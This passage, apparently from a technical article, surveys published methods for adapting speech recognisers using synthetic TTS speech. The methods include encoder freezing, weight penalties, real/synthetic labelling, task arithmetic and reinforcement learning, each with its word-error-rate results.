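| Encoder–decoder | Whole decoder | 13.65% | 18.96% |
| CTC | None | 31.84% | 31.08% |
| CTC | Final layer | 20.32% | 22.43% |

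These are large improvements from one voice. Joshi and Singh give no WER for fine-tuning every layer, but they report that unfreezing even one more layer of the CTC recogniser made it worse. They also used the same text to train a separate language model, which helped the original encoder–decoder choose between possible transcripts. This lowered its WER to 22.18% on searches and 31.62% on addresses, a much smaller improvement than fine-tuning on the synthetic speech.

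In *Developing RNN-T Models Surpassing High-Performance Hybrid Models with Customization Capability* (2020), Li, Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft reported the result of fine-tuning every layer. They adapted three speech recognisers to a new topic with synthetic speech in 300 voices, half of it with added noise and echo. Each recogniser had an encoder and a network that predicts the next piece of text from the previous ones, with a small network combining the two.

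| Layers fine-tuned | WER, 62 million parameters | WER, 94 million | WER, 147 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.41% | 14.75% | 15.39% |
| All | 22.97% | 19.72% | 19.63% |
| All except the encoder | 16.03% | 13.69% | 13.88% |

Fine-tuning on the same synthetic speech raised WER by more than four points when the encoder was trainable and lowered it by at least one point when the encoder was frozen. The researchers conclude that the encoder had adapted to the 300 synthetic speakers. Adding voices therefore doesn't always prevent full fine-tuning from raising WER.

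*A Domain Adaptation Framework for Speech Recognition Systems with Only Synthetic data* (2025) reports a similar result for Whisper, where fine-tuning only the decoder worked best when all the training speech was synthetic. To avoid storing a whole decoder for each subject, the researchers trained small adapters. An adapter changes a layer's output from *Wx* to *Wx* + *BAx*, where *W* stays fixed and *A* and *B* are much smaller matrices. Each adapter had less than 2% as many parameters as the recogniser. A developer can switch the adapter off to get the original recogniser back.

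Freezing a model's early layers works even when the model is very small. In *Training Keyword Spotters with Limited and Synthesized Speech Data*, Google researchers synthesised 35 words in each of 92 voices. They used these 3,220 clips to train either a keyword spotter from scratch or only its last layers, on top of a frozen speech model trained on about 200 million real clips.

| Training clips | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, last layers only |
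|---|---|---|
| 3,220 synthetic | 56.7% | 92.6% |
| 3,220 real | 88.7% | 95.3% |

With the frozen speech model, the gap between real and synthetic training shrank from 32 points to less than three. Changing the pitch and tempo of the synthetic clips or adding noise and echo did not significantly improve results, possibly because the frozen model was already robust to such differences.

### Penalising changes to the weights

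Instead of freezing parameters completely, developers can make them expensive to change. Elastic weight consolidation adds this term to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

θᵢ,old is the value of a parameter before fine-tuning, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the original task depends on that parameter. The term resembles the earlier formula for the rise in real loss, with *F*ᵢ as an estimate of the curvature, so it can partly stand in for real speech when fine-tuning uses only synthetic speech.

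Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared this penalty with freezing and replay in *Using Synthetic Audio to Improve the Recognition of Out-of-Vocabulary Words*. They wanted to teach an Alexa recogniser words missing from its 2,300 hours of training speech, such as "coronavirus". They used one voice to synthesise about 6,500 sentences containing such words, then tested the recogniser on real recordings of those sentences and on general speech. The errors below are relative to the original recogniser's WER on general speech.

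| Real share in fine-tuning | Encoder | Other layers | Errors, new words | Errors, general speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | – | – | 2.82 | 1.00 |
| 0% | Free | Free | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| 0% | Frozen | Free | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| 0% | Penalised | Free | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 0% | Frozen | Penalised | 1.66 | 1.07 |
| 70% | Free | Free | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 90% | Free | Free | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | Frozen | Free | 1.47 | 0.99 |
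| 90% | Penalised | Free | 1.44 | 0.99 |

Unrestricted fine-tuning on the single voice raised general errors by 60%. Freezing the encoder halved that increase and improved recognition of the new words. The remaining increase probably came partly from the text, since the recogniser had trained only on sentences with unusual words. Penalising changes to the other layers removed most of it but reversed much of the improvement on new words.

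Replay with a penalty on the encoder worked best overall. It reduced errors by 57% on new recordings of sentences with the same kind of words. Real recordings of the training sentences would still have been better. In runs without freezing or penalties, the relative error on new recordings was at most 0.87 after training on real speech, compared with at least 1.28 after training on synthetic speech.

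Freezing the encoder can increase errors if the new training material isn't ordinary audio. D'Alterio and colleagues also tried adapting their recogniser by feeding text straight into the encoder in place of audio. Without replay, general errors rose to about five times their original level, and to about 15 times with the encoder frozen.

### Keeping real and synthetic speech apart

The network can also process real and synthetic speech slightly differently. Hu and colleagues kept separate batch-normalisation statistics for each, filling every batch with only real or only synthetic speech. All the trained parameters were shared between the two.

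Separate statistics helped their large recogniser more than rejection sampling did, and using both worked best. With both, the WER was 2.6% on clean speech and 6.5% on harder speech, compared with 2.9% and 6.9% from real speech alone. They also trained keyword detectors with both methods. For "stop", the average false-alarm rate was 3.5% with real speech alone, 2.1% when synthetic speech was added without either method, and 1.5% with both methods.

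Developers can also label each recording as real or synthetic, which doesn't require batch normalisation. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *ZeSTA* to adapt a small TTS system to a particular speaker. They kept 10% of the speaker's training recordings, usually about 15 to 40 sentences, and replaced the rest with synthetic speech in a clone of the speaker's voice. The system learned a short list of numbers for each label. When generating speech, they always used the "real" label. In some versions, they used each real recording three times, which raised the real share from about 10% to 25%.

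The table shows results for audiobook readers, with clones from the TTS system Fish-Speech. Similarity measures how close the adapted system's voice is to the speaker's, and WER is Whisper's word error rate when it transcribes the generated speech.

| Training speech | Similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 10% real only | 0.818 | 12.5% |
| Real and cloned | 0.765 | 10.3% |
| Real and cloned, real repeated | 0.770 | 10.5% |
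| Real and cloned, labelled | 0.807 | 10.9% |
| Real and cloned, labelled, real repeated | 0.815 | 10.6% |

Adding clones made the speech clearer but less like the speaker. Repeating the real recordings hardly helped on its own, while the labels restored most of the similarity. Listeners judged the version with both changes closer to the speaker 71% of the time. When the clones imitated someone else of the same gender, they didn't make the speech clearer even with labels: WER was 12.4%, about the same as without clones. Choi and colleagues didn't test labels on a recogniser, which outputs text and so has no voice to preserve.

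Some methods instead train the model to treat real and synthetic speech alike. Ogun and colleagues describe one that penalises a recogniser when it makes different predictions for real and synthetic versions of the same sentence.

### Correcting the weights after training

If synthetic speech always moves a recogniser's weights in roughly the same direction, a developer could measure the shift on one subject and reverse it on another. Su and colleagues do this with task arithmetic:

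θ_new = θ_syn,target + λ(θ_real,source − θ_syn,source)

One method fine-tunes two copies of a speech recogniser on source subjects such as music and cooking, one copy on real speech and the other on synthetic speech. It subtracts the synthetic copy's weights from the real copy's, scales the difference by λ, and adds it to a recogniser fine-tuned on synthetic speech about the target subject. This requires no real speech about the target.

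Su and colleagues tested the method on spoken commands about 18 topics, using each in turn as the target. With a small version of Whisper and the BARK TTS system, average WER fell from 21.16% to 19.04%, a relative drop of 10.03%. Sixteen topics improved, but the median improvement was only about 5%. WER fell from 27.16% to 16.87% for general commands but rose from 15.45% to 20.38% for weather commands.

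The benefit depended a lot on the TTS system. On four of the subjects, the average improvement was only 1.9% with SpeechT5 and 3.1% with XTTS. The best λ also varied, and was around 0.3 to 0.5 for the small Whisper model. A developer without real speech about the target subject would have to choose λ on another subject and hope that it also works on the target.

Averaging separate corrections from each source subject worked better. On the same four subjects with BARK, it lowered average WER from 20.70% to 16.92%, and results for weather no longer got worse. But the researchers took most of these four subjects from the extremes of the earlier results, so the average may not be typical.

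### Rewarding whole transcripts

Supervised fine-tuning uses the usual training loss, which scores a recogniser on each piece of text in turn. Kumar and colleagues compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, using the same 54 hours of synthetic banking calls with many voices and added room echo.

For each recording, the recogniser generates four transcripts, and each gets a reward of 1 minus its WER. A transcript's score is its reward minus the average of the four rewards, divided by their standard deviation. Transcripts with WERs of 0%, 10%, 10% and 60% would score about 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. Training makes the first three more likely and the last one less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

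| Fine-tuning | WER, real training speech | WER, synthetic training speech | Inserted words, synthetic training speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.44% | 66.44% | 42.18% |
| Supervised | 10.27% | 36.71% | 24.79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.78% | 22.09% | 8.39% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 9.49% | 20.21% | 8.60% |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning did about equally well with real speech, but with synthetic speech, reinforcement learning gave a word error rate 14.6 points lower. The rate of inserted words was 16.4 points lower, which more than accounts for the improvement, while missing words were somewhat more common.

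Kumar and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning teaches the recogniser to produce the right text even where the synthetic speech is unclear, so it comes to rely on likely wording instead of the audio. On real calls, the fine-tuned recogniser sometimes added tens or hundreds of words after the person had stopped speaking, and it assigned those words high probabilities. Reinforcement learning discourages this because a long run of inserted words greatly lowers the reward for the whole transcript.

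The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning wasn't quite even, because fine-tuning used a learning rate five times as high and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Fine-tuning also changed the recogniser's internal processing much more. But those changes can't be the main cause of the insertions, because applying reinforcement learning afterwards removed most of the insertions and left the internal processing almost the same. The best result from synthetic speech still had about twice the WER of the result from real speech.

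### With one voice and little real speech

A developer in this position should usually start with a recogniser already trained on many people's speech, freeze its encoder and fine-tune the rest. This is the only remedy here that two studies have tested with a single voice and found to help on real speech. It suits projects that need the recogniser to learn new words, such as product names or medical terms.

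The few real recordings are most valuable as a test set. If there are enough to spare, or if the original training speech is available, the developer can include real speech in every batch and start with a synthetic share of 25% or less. Without any real speech for training, the developer can penalize changes to the unfrozen layers, which can protect general accuracy but makes the model somewhat less accurate on the new words.

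Reinforcement learning and task arithmetic are worth trying next, although neither study tested them with a single voice. For task arithmetic, the developer could synthesise the transcripts of a public speech collection in the same voice and use the collection's real recordings for comparison.

Freezing the encoder is the wrong choice if the recogniser struggles with how speakers sound, for example because they are children or have an unfamiliar accent. The encoder needs to change to handle those speakers, and a single synthetic voice is poor training data for that. The developer would do better to record more people, even briefly, and clone their voices.
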